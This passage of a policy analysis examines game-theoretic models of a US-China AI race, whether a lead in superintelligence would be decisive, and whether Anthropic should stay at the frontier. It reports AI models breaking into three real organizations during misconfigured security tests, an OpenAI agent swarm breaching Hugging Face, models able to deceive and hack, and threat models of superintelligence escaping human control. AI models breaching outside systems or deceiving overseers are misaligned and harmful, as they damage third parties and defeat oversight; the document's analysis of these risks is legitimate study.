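Tan presents his result as a contrast to RAND's, but it agrees with the right-hand column of RAND's payoff table. He assumes the rival is accelerating, so his countries cannot choose a world in which nobody deploys. His main addition is the follower's share, S. With S = 0.4 and D = 100, leading is worth −18.4 and following −13.6, so the country prefers to wait. A ceiling on capability that lets followers catch up would raise S. In this model, racing can therefore be better than waiting in an unbounded world but worse in a bounded one, the reverse of the sign change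 in the RAND example.

Both models assume that a cautious country cannot reduce the danger once its rival races. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, drop that assumption. They model two firms, though they think the results may also apply to the United States and China. Their race has no finish line, and each firm continuously earns profits that grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

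Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle, a disaster could end both firms' profits for good. The firms can race at full speed or *pace*, meaning the leader keeps its capability at the level safety knowledge has reached and lets the rival catch up.

The result depends on the effective hazard, which is roughly the rate of disaster that racing brings, averaged over the future:

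- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and permanent pacing is not.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are stable.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are at 0.5 and 1. If safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can (g = 0.9), the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so pacing becomes possible at much lower levels of danger.

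Above the upper boundary in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. The danger comes from the most advanced system in existence, and the leader controls how advanced that is, so slowing down gives it a period of safety until the rival catches up. This can't happen in RAND's model, where both countries suffer the full harm as soon as either races, so a country that holds back alone avoids none of it. A government's position is closer to that of Fudenberg and Koh's leader if it is well ahead, and to that of RAND's cautious country if it is behind.

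In this model too, racing changes from beneficial to harmful as the hazard rises. Below the lower boundary, both firms earn more by racing than by pacing, because their profits grow and the danger is slight. Between the boundaries, both would prefer to pace but can still end up racing. The firms' profits don't include the harm a disaster would do to everyone else, so racing becomes harmful to society at a lower hazard than it does to the firms.

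Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can develop new models internally before its rival notices, it can build a larger lead before the rival responds. *Racing to the Precipice* found that knowledge of other teams' capabilities generally makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in its model choose their safety level once and cannot react to one another. Inspections and intelligence are more useful when a country can threaten to respond to what it finds.

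### If AGI may be a long way off

So far AGI has been certain to arrive, or the race has had no end. Abraham and colleagues also consider a race in rounds. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries then collect returns from ordinary progress in AI before the next round begins. Let C be a country's return when both are cautious (a payoff here, not the ceiling) and F its return when it races alone. If each country fixes its strategy until AGI arrives, mutual caution is stable when

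((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

The left side contains all the AGI terms, and it shrinks toward zero as p approaches 1. In the limit, only the interim returns matter, so mutual caution is stable if C is larger than F.

With A = 100, B = 1, x = 0.3 and c = 5 again, the second bracket is 14.8. Caution might earn 1 more per round than racing, perhaps because careful products fail less often. If p = 0.9, so that AGI takes ten rounds on average, the left side is then 1.64 and racing is the better choice. If p = 0.95, or twenty rounds on average, it is 0.78 and caution is stable. If racing earns more before AGI arrives, a longer wait can instead make caution unstable. With c = 50, caution is stable in the one-round game, but if F exceeds C by 1, it stops being stable once p is above about 0.97.

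In the model by Abraham and her co-authors, AGI always arrives eventually if p is below 1, so p measures how long it takes. A ceiling limits how much power AI can ever give. A bounded world could therefore be one in which AGI arrives next year but being first is worth little, which would make A − B small without changing p. Reading p close to 1 as a bounded world is an interpretation that Abraham and her co-authors do not make. It works best if the ceiling lies below AGI itself, because the countries then compete indefinitely over ordinary AI products and weapons.

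Threats can make caution stable in more cases. Suppose both countries are cautious until one races, and then both race permanently. The country that races first gets F for one round and the lower return from mutual racing in every later round. As p approaches 1, the one-round gain becomes negligible, and caution is stable as long as C is larger than the return from mutual racing.

For example, let C be 2, F be 3 and the return from mutual racing be 1, with the same AGI payoffs, c = 5 and p = 0.9. A country that raced would gain only about 3.8 and lose 14 in future returns and avoided risk. Without the threat it would race, since F is larger than C. But the threat works only if each country can tell when the other has started racing.

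Repeating the game makes the rivalry worse, however, in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND. The paper models the United States and China as countries that can sabotage each other's progress. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Sudden "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike also worsen the rivalry. Conditions that could support cooperation appear only when Root adds existential and other systemic risks that build up over time.

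Sabotage changes the case for racing if machine capability has a low ceiling. In the other models, the downside of racing is the risk of an AI catastrophe, which a low ceiling might nearly remove. Those models omit the damage a rival may do to the racing country's data centres and power supply. A government could provoke that damage by racing for a decisive lead, and then find that AI cannot provide one.

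### Why another model favours pausing when the prize is small

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) argues that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a country's own interest. In its model, two countries each choose whether to race or to pause and make their AI as safe as possible. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Loss of control is worth K less than a safe win (the paper writes C for K). A country that wins after racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that wins after pausing causes none.

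A parameter σ describes how much the outcome depends on chance. If the two countries are equally capable and σ = 0.2, racing against a country that pauses raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 68%. The additional wins are worth 0.18W. The cost is 0.68 × 0.15 × (1 + K), because a catastrophe destroys the value of the win and adds the loss K. Pausing is therefore the best reply to a country that pauses if K is at least 1.76W − 1. The formulas of Roussel and colleagues also make it the best reply to a racer if K is at least 3.16W − 1. Some examples:

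| Winner's advantage W | Pausing is the best reply to a pauser if K is at least | Pausing is the best reply to a racer if K is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 2.16 |

With W = 1 and K = 1, the countries are in a coordination game, since each wants to do what the other does, whether that is pausing or racing. At K = 3, each would pause even if the other raced. This again differs from RAND's result, for a reason similar to the one in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A country that pauses still wins 32% of the time, and when it wins, nobody causes a catastrophe.

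Countries of unequal strength may prefer different choices. Suppose W = 1, K = 1, and one country would win 80% of the time if both made the same choice. The leader pauses whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. The weaker country races because that is its best chance of overtaking the leader.

At W = 0.3, an evenly matched country pauses even if losing control does no harm beyond the lost prize (K = 0), because mutual pausing is worth 0.85 to each country and racing alone is worth 0.80. This seems to contradict the RAND example (A = 12, B = 10), in which a small prize was still worth racing for. If a small W meant a bounded world, pausing would be the better choice there in one model and racing in the other.

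The models differ partly in what happens while nobody has superintelligence. In RAND's repeated version, the countries benefit from ordinary progress, and those benefits determine the result when AGI is far off. Roussel and colleagues leave such benefits out, and in their model one of the two countries always builds superintelligence, even if both pause. They describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but the countries' chances of winning always add up to 100%, so σ only changes how much the winner depends on chance.

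The 15% risk matters even more. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. In one, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to disasters on the scale of human extinction or permanent loss of control. In the paper's model, the risk stays at 15% however small W is. A low W therefore describes an unbounded world with a small prize for coming first, where a superintelligence can still escape human control but the loser shares most of its benefits.

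In a bounded world, AI cannot overcome organized human opposition, so a permanent loss of control should be far less likely, although accidents and misuse are still possible. If racing still raises the chance of winning to 68% but carries a lower risk of losing control, then at W = 0.3 and K = 0, racing against a country that pauses is worthwhile when that risk is below about 8%. At a risk of 1%, racing is worthwhile unless losing control is nearly seven times as bad as a safe win is good.

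## Whether a lead in AI becomes decisive power

Game models of the AI race assume a prize for the winner. Whether the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage depends on factors they leave out, such as how quickly that country could turn new software into weapons and whether nuclear deterrence would still work.

### The argument for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to bring billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could advance military technology by a century in less than ten years. He illustrates the power of such a lead with the Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition with a technological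 lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and over 3,000 tanks.

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. If AI compressed a century of progress into ten years, a country two or three years ahead would have technology 20 or 30 years ahead by ordinary standards. If AI only doubled the speed of military research, the same lead would be worth four to six years. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or the frictions that could slow research, but says a decisive advantage wouldn't take anything godlike.

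Dario Amodei proposes a milder plan in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up AI quickly and delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would use AI to gain military superiority and would share the benefits of AI with countries that support it, until even its adversaries would do better to join than to compete. The coalition's advantage might be temporary, but Amodei hopes it could become an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the position democracies held when the Soviet Union collapsed.

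Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, identify four premises behind the case for racing:

- AGI is technically feasible soon.
- A country that controls AGI while its competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage.
- National security depends on which country that is.
- Some rival is racing already or is likely to.

In a bounded world the second premise is false by definition, but the other three could still be true.

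Aschenbrenner also wants a lead for the sake of safety. A country two years ahead could stop for six months to make sure it can control its systems, which a country two months ahead couldn't do. He thinks a treaty would be too unstable, since either side could gain the decisive advantage with a few months of secret work. Instead, he wants the United States to wait until it is clearly going to win, then offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for limits on the spread of dangerous AI. But China would have the most reason to attack at that point, and Aschenbrenner himself expects tremendous incentives for first strikes.

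### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant that superintelligence would be decisive, and that states understand this and want above all to survive. They argue that, under these assumptions, racing is a bad idea even for the country most likely to win.

They set two conditions for a decisive military advantage. AI must bring a sudden leap in military power, because rivals could match gradual gains with their own projects or intervene before the leader got too far ahead. It must also defeat nuclear deterrence, so that a nuclear power can no longer credibly threaten to retaliate.

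Aschenbrenner believes superintelligence could meet the second condition because better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*). He argues that a disarming strike would have to work the first time, without a realistic test, against a defender who can use decoys, move weapons at random and disconnect systems from networks. If he is right, even a country with a huge economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

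Suppose, however, that superintelligence meets both conditions. A nuclear power that expects to lose its deterrent then has reason to attack its rival's data centres and chip factories before the project is finished. It might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, and hope to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman look for ways in which the racing country could avoid this danger:

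- Its rivals might not realize what superintelligence could do. But then they aren't racing, and the country has no reason to race either.
- It might keep the project secret. But its use of electricity, its supply chains and the movements of its researchers would probably give it away.
- Its rivals might refrain from attacking because they expect to win. But then the race is so close that nobody has time for safety.

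Good security can stop rivals from keeping up by stealing the research, but that gives them more reason to attack.

The race also makes it harder to control the AI. To be decisive, a system would have to overcome the other advanced AI systems of its time as well as today's armies, so it would probably have to improve extremely fast. Katzke and Futerman point out that at that speed, control methods may stop working before anyone can replace them. Losing control would also be worse, since by assumption the system can defeat any army.

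The third danger is domestic. A system that lets a government dominate other countries also gives the few people who control it an advantage over their own courts, parliament and army. Katzke and Futerman think this could make a coup much easier. A country that races an authoritarian rival to protect liberal democracy may therefore lose its own democracy as a result of winning.

A low limit on machine capability removes most of this argument, but it also removes the decisive power that a lead could bring. The danger of war remains because it depends on what leaders believe. In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller argues that a country could attack because it fears a rival is close to being able to launch a disarming strike, even if such a strike is technically impossible.

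Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that a faster and more open race could reduce this danger by shortening the period in which countries have to guess at each other's capabilities. Miles Brundage replies that speed is dangerous because competition makes companies and governments cut corners. Kreps's argument also seems to depend on openness, which a race for military advantage would discourage.

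### When restraint is the best reply

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a *trust dilemma*, a coordination game in which both countries like mutual restraint best. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table prints these last two numbers in the reverse of the usual order, but the text makes the meaning clear.)

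If q is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better when q is above 1/9, or about 11%. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, q would have to be above 50%. The worse a race would be compared with mutual restraint, the less certain each country has to be that the other is complying, which is why Katzke and Futerman think countries could manage with imperfect inspections.

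Some readers objected, however, that mutual restraint could be best for the citizens of both countries even though each state would rather be the only one racing. One of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows how this could happen. The United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, which it considers just as bad. A state that cares only about its survival would therefore build the system.

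Now suppose there is also a 15% chance that a superintelligence under human control would end American democracy. For a citizen who considers this equally bad, building the system carries a risk of 10% + 0.9 × 15% = 23.5%, which is more than 20%. For an official who expects to be among those in control, the risk is still 10%. The danger to democracy gives citizens a reason to oppose a race, but it may not deter the people who decide whether to have one.

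Katzke and Futerman do not object to a country seeking a general technological lead over its rivals. They say this was still the dominant aim of American policy in 2024 and need not include a race to superintelligence. The difference between the two aims also matters for arms control. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found that countries can control a technology most easily when its military uses are easy to distinguish from its civilian ones and the economy does not depend on it. Katzke and Futerman, who rely on this work, think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, although AI in general would not.

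In their own paper for the RAND collection, Vaynman and Volpe are less hopeful. They put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so intertwined that inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. They instead propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognizable, for example with watermarks or separate hardware. Whether superintelligence is an exception depends on how it arrives. A secret crash programme might stand out, but if commercial models improve step by step, no clear line separates a general lead in AI from a race to superintelligence. Companies already sell the models they use to advance the frontier, so I expect that line to be hard to find.

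### How far ahead a country has to be

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether a small lead would be decisive. The advantage may depend on the size of the gap, so that a country with AI at level 30 dominates one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Supporters of racing seem to imagine instead a level of capability at which AI overpowers anyone even one level behind.

Rivals can keep the gap small by sabotaging the leader's data centres, copying its model by training their own on the model's answers, or stealing the model's weights. On a five-level scale of security against such theft, where the top level withstands the most determined attacks by well-resourced states, AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3.

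Suppose the leader gains ten levels a year and a rival steals its newest model every six months. If the rival has the chips and skill to run what it steals, the gap never exceeds five levels. To get 15 levels ahead, the leader would have to prevent theft for 18 months or progress three times as fast.

An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, might provide that speed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that it would also make loss of control more likely, and a country that has lost control of its AI has no advantage over anyone. They don't consider any of these points conclusive, since AI may also help companies keep thieves out.

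They sum up their case by changing the payoffs in a game between two countries. They intend the numbers to show only the order of the outcomes, but the numbers also determine how likely the rival's restraint must be before holding back becomes the better choice:

| Step in the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Required chance that the rival holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
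| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | No chance is high enough |
| A race is more dangerous than supporters think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | No chance is high enough |
| Winning may not be decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | No chance is high enough (a tie at 100%) |
| Cooperation is possible and brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Above 33% |

The first two changes make racing less attractive, but they don't make restraint better than racing. Even in the third row, racing is no worse for a country than restraint if its rival holds back, and better if its rival races. Only the value of cooperation turns the game into a trust dilemma, so a reader who doubts that the United States and China can cooperate has little reason to accept the conclusion.

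The argument could be stronger, however. In the second step, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff only when both countries race, although a country that races alone can also lose control of its AI. If the payoff for racing alone fell by one point for this danger and by another because winning may not be decisive, it would be 2. Holding back would then be better whenever the rival was more than 50% likely to do the same, even if cooperation brought no added benefit.

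They also argue that without a decisive prize there is no race, because a race needs a finish line. They note that nobody speaks of a race for gross domestic product. Losing would also be much less frightening, because the other countries could resist the winner together and might catch up. Whether this counts as a race is partly a matter of definition. A government in a bounded world can still cut safety to be first with a useful product or weapon, but it can't justify the risk by claiming that second place means permanent defeat.

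### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that countries deter each other from seeking superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that gets close. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and argue that it already describes the situation between the leading powers. The threats range from covert sabotage and cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could buy time but not stop progress, since better algorithms and chips would eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. If defences against hacking and sabotage improved, only missiles would be left, and a country might fire them at a data centre on a false suspicion. Mueller adds that the threat of retaliation does little to deter covert attacks if the victim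 can't tell who was responsible. The delay might be worth these risks in an unbounded world, but in a bounded world countries would be risking war to prevent a superintelligence that could not be built anyway.

### If power comes from using AI widely

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe studied how earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, changed military power, and their account better fits a world where machine capability is bounded. Katzke and Futerman take it to imply that a country can stay competitive without being at the technological forefront, because the gains come gradually and spread across borders. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude from the same work that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly, since military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones.

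On this view, the leading country is the one that uses AI most widely and effectively in its factories, offices and armed forces, even if another country has the best model. As a crude illustration, let a country's gain be the capability of its AI multiplied by the share of its economy that uses it. A country with a capability of 100 and a share of 10% gains 10, while one with a capability of 80 and a share of 40% gains 32. If capability cannot exceed 80, the first country's better laboratory gives it no advantage, and its gain falls to 8.

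A government that accepts this account would spend more on electricity, training and manufacturing than on reaching the next model a few months early. Cutting safety to be first would gain it little, and accidents could make firms and armies slower to adopt AI.

Aschenbrenner answers that robots could build factories that build more robots, so production would speed up along with research. He also answers that if progress were fast enough, the first superintelligences might win before anyone had deployed them widely, for example by hacking an opponent's forces. His Gulf War example supports the value of better technology more than it supports this second answer, because the coalition won with weapons it had already manufactured and soldiers it had already trained. The disagreement is therefore over whether AI can defeat an army through software alone. If AI needs factories first, rivals have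 time to see the danger and respond.

### What American and Chinese policy assumes

American policy has drawn on both accounts. In its 2024 report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI before anyone else. Such a programme makes sense mainly if machine capability is unbounded, because being first could then be decisive.

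The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it imperative that the United States and its allies win. The wording implies a finish line, which on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument implies a decisive prize. But a government can also call ordinary competition over markets and technology a "race" without assuming anything about superintelligence.

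Investment in data centres is even harder to assign to one world. In January 2025, President Biden ordered federal agencies to speed up construction of AI infrastructure, and President Trump then backed Stargate, a private project whose investors promised between $100 billion and $500 billion. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) treats these decisions as steps towards a race and notes that the Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in today's money. But a country also needs data centres to run AI throughout its economy, so they would be useful in a bounded world too.

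Controls on chip exports are better evidence of what a government expects. Late in Biden's term, the United States introduced new controls on advanced chips and models to keep them from potential AI rivals. If machine capability is unbounded, delaying a rival by a few months could be worth almost any loss of sales, but if it is bounded, the seller gives up income to slow a competitor that will probably catch up anyway. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog review of Aschenbrenner's forecasts, counts the later loosening of export controls among the departures from the security response Aschenbrenner expected. Selling more chips is easier to justify if AI is an important industry than if it is about to become a decisive weapon, although a government might also sell them because it believes its overall lead in computing power is safe.

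Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither public statements nor evidence about investment supported the claim that China was racing to AGI. That finding fits a policy of spreading AI through the economy. It also weakens the fourth premise of the argument for racing, but only for the time of the study. Aschenbrenner expects the Chinese government to make an enormous effort once it realizes what is at stake, and an American race could persuade it.

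AI Frontiers recommended in April 2025 that the two governments begin a dialogue on superintelligence, including technical experts as well as officials, and work out how each could check that the other was holding back. The two countries agreed to a dialogue on AI in September 2026. They lose little by talking if AI levels off. If it doesn't, the talks could give each government some of the confidence it needs to hold back, but only if they lead to checks that both sides trust.

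## Whether a safety-focused developer should stay at the frontier

A *safety-focused developer* is a company that builds frontier AI, meaning some of the most capable systems in existence, and says it does so to make the outcome safer. Anthropic is the best-known example. Like a government deciding whether to race, such a company has to consider what its rivals would do without it, but it also hopes to change how they behave.

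### Anthropic's argument and its critics

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that AI might have an impact comparable to the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps starting within a decade, and that it wasn't confident this would go well. Its case for building AI anyway is that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have careful developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Anthropic has called this a "calculated bet". kouteiheika, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, quotes and rejects that passage, and fears that the rich and powerful will monopolize the technology behind closed doors.

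A company at the frontier can also study the strongest models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares research on the alignment risks of 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from today's models because, unlike those from 2023, they can deceive and hack to a significant extent.

The last part of the argument is influence over other companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies copy Anthropic's published safety methods and compete with it for staff who care about safety. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practices made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in a practice after a few candidates have mentioned it.

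Critics answer that each additional strong competitor leaves less time to make AI safe, because it brings in more money and pushes the others to hurry. Andy Matuschak complains in his notes on *Anthropic* that *Core views* never discusses the huge incentives to accelerate that the company, its funders and its staff would face, or why other laboratories would pay attention to its safety work. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models, and that Anthropic then advanced the frontier with Claude 3 Opus without acknowledging a change of policy.

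Amodei accepts part of this criticism. He writes that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi takes this as a reason not to lead, since Anthropic could set an example from second place without drawing everyone into a faster race. Anthropic has also argued the opposite. Its critic Nathan Calvin, whose complaints appear in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, lists its comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

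### Displacement, acceleration and influence

The dispute is easier to judge if we separate three effects. *Displacement* is the change in who reaches powerful AI first. *Acceleration* is the time everybody loses because one more strong company is competing. *Influence* is the company's effect on other developers, the law and what researchers can study.

Let q be the company's chance of being first, s the risk of catastrophe if it is, and o the risk if somebody else is. Its presence brings powerful AI forward by t months, and each month of preparation would have removed m percentage points of risk. Its influence lowers the other developers' risk by d. Staying at the frontier then lowers the total risk by

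q(o − s) + (1 − q)d − mt.

Suppose, for illustration, that the company has a 25% chance of being first, and that the risk is 10% if it is first and 15% if another developer is. Displacement then removes 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 percentage points of risk. If the company's participation also brings powerful AI three months sooner, and each month adds m percentage points of risk, acceleration adds 3m points. Leaving influence aside, the company does net good if m is below about 0.42 and net harm if it is above that.

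The company's influence on its rivals can change the answer in either direction. If its example lowers their risk from 15% to 14%, the total risk falls by another 0.75 percentage points and the break-even value of a month rises to 0.67. If competition instead makes the rivals less careful and raises their risk to 16%, the break-even value falls to 0.17. The benefit of displacement also depends on whom the company displaces. If another careful developer with a risk of 11% would have taken its place, the company's 25% chance of winning lowers the total risk by only 0.25 points.

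Amodei himself believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. Suppose that one year would lower the risk from 15% to 10%. Each month would then lower it by 5/12 of a percentage point, or about 0.42, which is exactly the break-even value in the example. If the same reduction took two years, each month would lower the risk by about 0.21 points, and the company's presence would be beneficial.

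However, some months are more useful to researchers than others. If a competitor causes both the first models worth studying and the dangerous ones to arrive three months earlier, researchers still have the same amount of time between the two. If only the dangerous models arrive earlier, researchers lose three of the most valuable months. On Amodei's reasoning, speeding up the field in 2023 could therefore have done much less harm than speeding it up now.

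The case for staying can also weaken as Anthropic's influence succeeds. Suppose rivals have copied enough of its practices to lower their risk to 12%, and would keep those practices if it left. Anthropic's remaining advantage as a possible winner is then 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 points. If staying still brought powerful AI forward by three months, it would be justified only if each month of delay were worth less than 0.17 points, or if Anthropic had more influence to offer.

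### What remains if capability levels off

In a bounded world, the catastrophe that dominates this calculation becomes very unlikely. The three effects don't all change in the same way:

| Effect | Unbounded world | Bounded world |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | A more careful winner lowers the risk of catastrophe | Customers get a somewhat safer product |
| Acceleration | People have less time to prepare | Useful products and medicines arrive sooner |
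| Influence | Better safeguards at other companies could prevent a catastrophe | Better safeguards prevent ordinary harm, but strict rules may cost more than they save |

If machine capability is limited, the benefit of displacing a less careful developer shrinks but does not become a harm. For example, if the risks were 0.10% and 0.15% instead of 10% and 15%, the gain would fall from 1.25 percentage points to 0.0125. The effect of speeding up AI development changes from a harm to a benefit, because getting AI with limited capability earlier is mostly good. The value of the company's influence usually shrinks too, but it can become negative if the company persuades governments to adopt expensive rules against a superintelligence that never arrives.

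Revenue matters more in a bounded world, as a rough sign of how useful the products are. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue as $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. But the benefit to society is much smaller if customers could have bought an almost equally good model elsewhere. Ordinary harms also count against that benefit. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that Anthropic concedes in its share prospectus that nobody fully understands how regular use affects mental health and cognitive development, and that the risks to children may be particularly acute.

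Staying at the frontier can therefore be good in a bounded world and bad in an unbounded one, but only if a month is valuable enough. Suppose the ordinary benefits are worth as much as a 0.1-point cut in catastrophe risk. If a month is worth 0.6 points in an unbounded world, the company adds 3 × 0.6 − 1.25 = 0.55 points of risk there, and the break-even probability of an unbounded world is 0.1/0.65, or about 15%. If a month is worth 0.3 points, the company lowers the risk there by 0.35 points, and staying is right in both worlds.

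### Whether Anthropic is safer than the companies it displaces

The displacement effect depends on a real difference in risk between Anthropic and its rivals. Much of the evidence concerns the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, no company had published such a policy before. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

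Anthropic dropped that unilateral promise in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version replaces the promise with a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, which outsiders review. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its main commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

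One reasonable argument for the change is that a trailing company cannot slow the frontier by stopping, as models of the AI race also suggest, so its pause might only give the lead to a less careful developer. But the old promise covered exactly the case in which rivals continue and Anthropic cannot make its own model safe. A company that continues in that case takes much the same risk as its rivals, so displacing them achieves little. GovAI thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company would not follow in practice. It values the new reports but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

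Outside reviewers have criticised those reports. METR (2026) found that the February risk report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. METR viewed the August report more favourably, agreeing that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but it thought the public version understated how fast progress was accelerating (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

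Anthropic also met one of its roadmap goals early. It had planned to build, by January 2027, an internal method that finds ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that an automated system achieved this on 6 October 2026. Anthropic made the comparison itself, but the goal was specific enough that the company could have missed it.

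The security incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 are harder to reconcile with the image of a careful company. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, starting in April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026). Anthropic then halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier environments for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

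One of Calvin's complaints is that Anthropic told Congress the incidents resulted from misconfiguration and were not evidence of misaligned goals, a statement it later walked back. Amodei calls the incidents similar to, but less severe than, the attack in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. He says every frontier company should act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it. Although the pause shows that Anthropic will give up some training time for safety after an accident, its own systems can do serious damage by mistake, as the breaches show.

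Amodei answered Calvin by listing decisions that had hurt Anthropic. The company supported California's AI safety law SB 53, delayed Mythos, clashed with the US Department of War, backed export controls and refused to sell to companies based in China. thezvi accepts that these decisions hurt Anthropic a lot, but thinks that circumstances forced several of them.

Anthropic's future decisions will depend on who controls it. Ordinary shareholders have no say in how the company is run, which protects the founders from investors who want faster growth but also means that the public has to trust the founders. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees can together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to take charge once enough founders have left.

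None of this evidence supports a precise numerical comparison, such as 10% versus 15%. Anthropic probably takes more precautions than some developers would in its place, but it would have to keep doing so even when a precaution meant losing the lead. The February 2026 policy makes that less certain.

### How much time Anthropic costs

Anthropic's growth shows that it is a strong competitor. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that its revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- or fourfold for OpenAI. The combined revenue of the frontier companies he counts, which exclude Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold so far in 2026. More revenue pays for more computing power, which helps build better models.

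Anthropic's growth rate has varied over the year. thezvi puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, a 45% increase over three months that he considers disappointing by the company's standards. He estimates its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, while The New Republic cites $475 billion.

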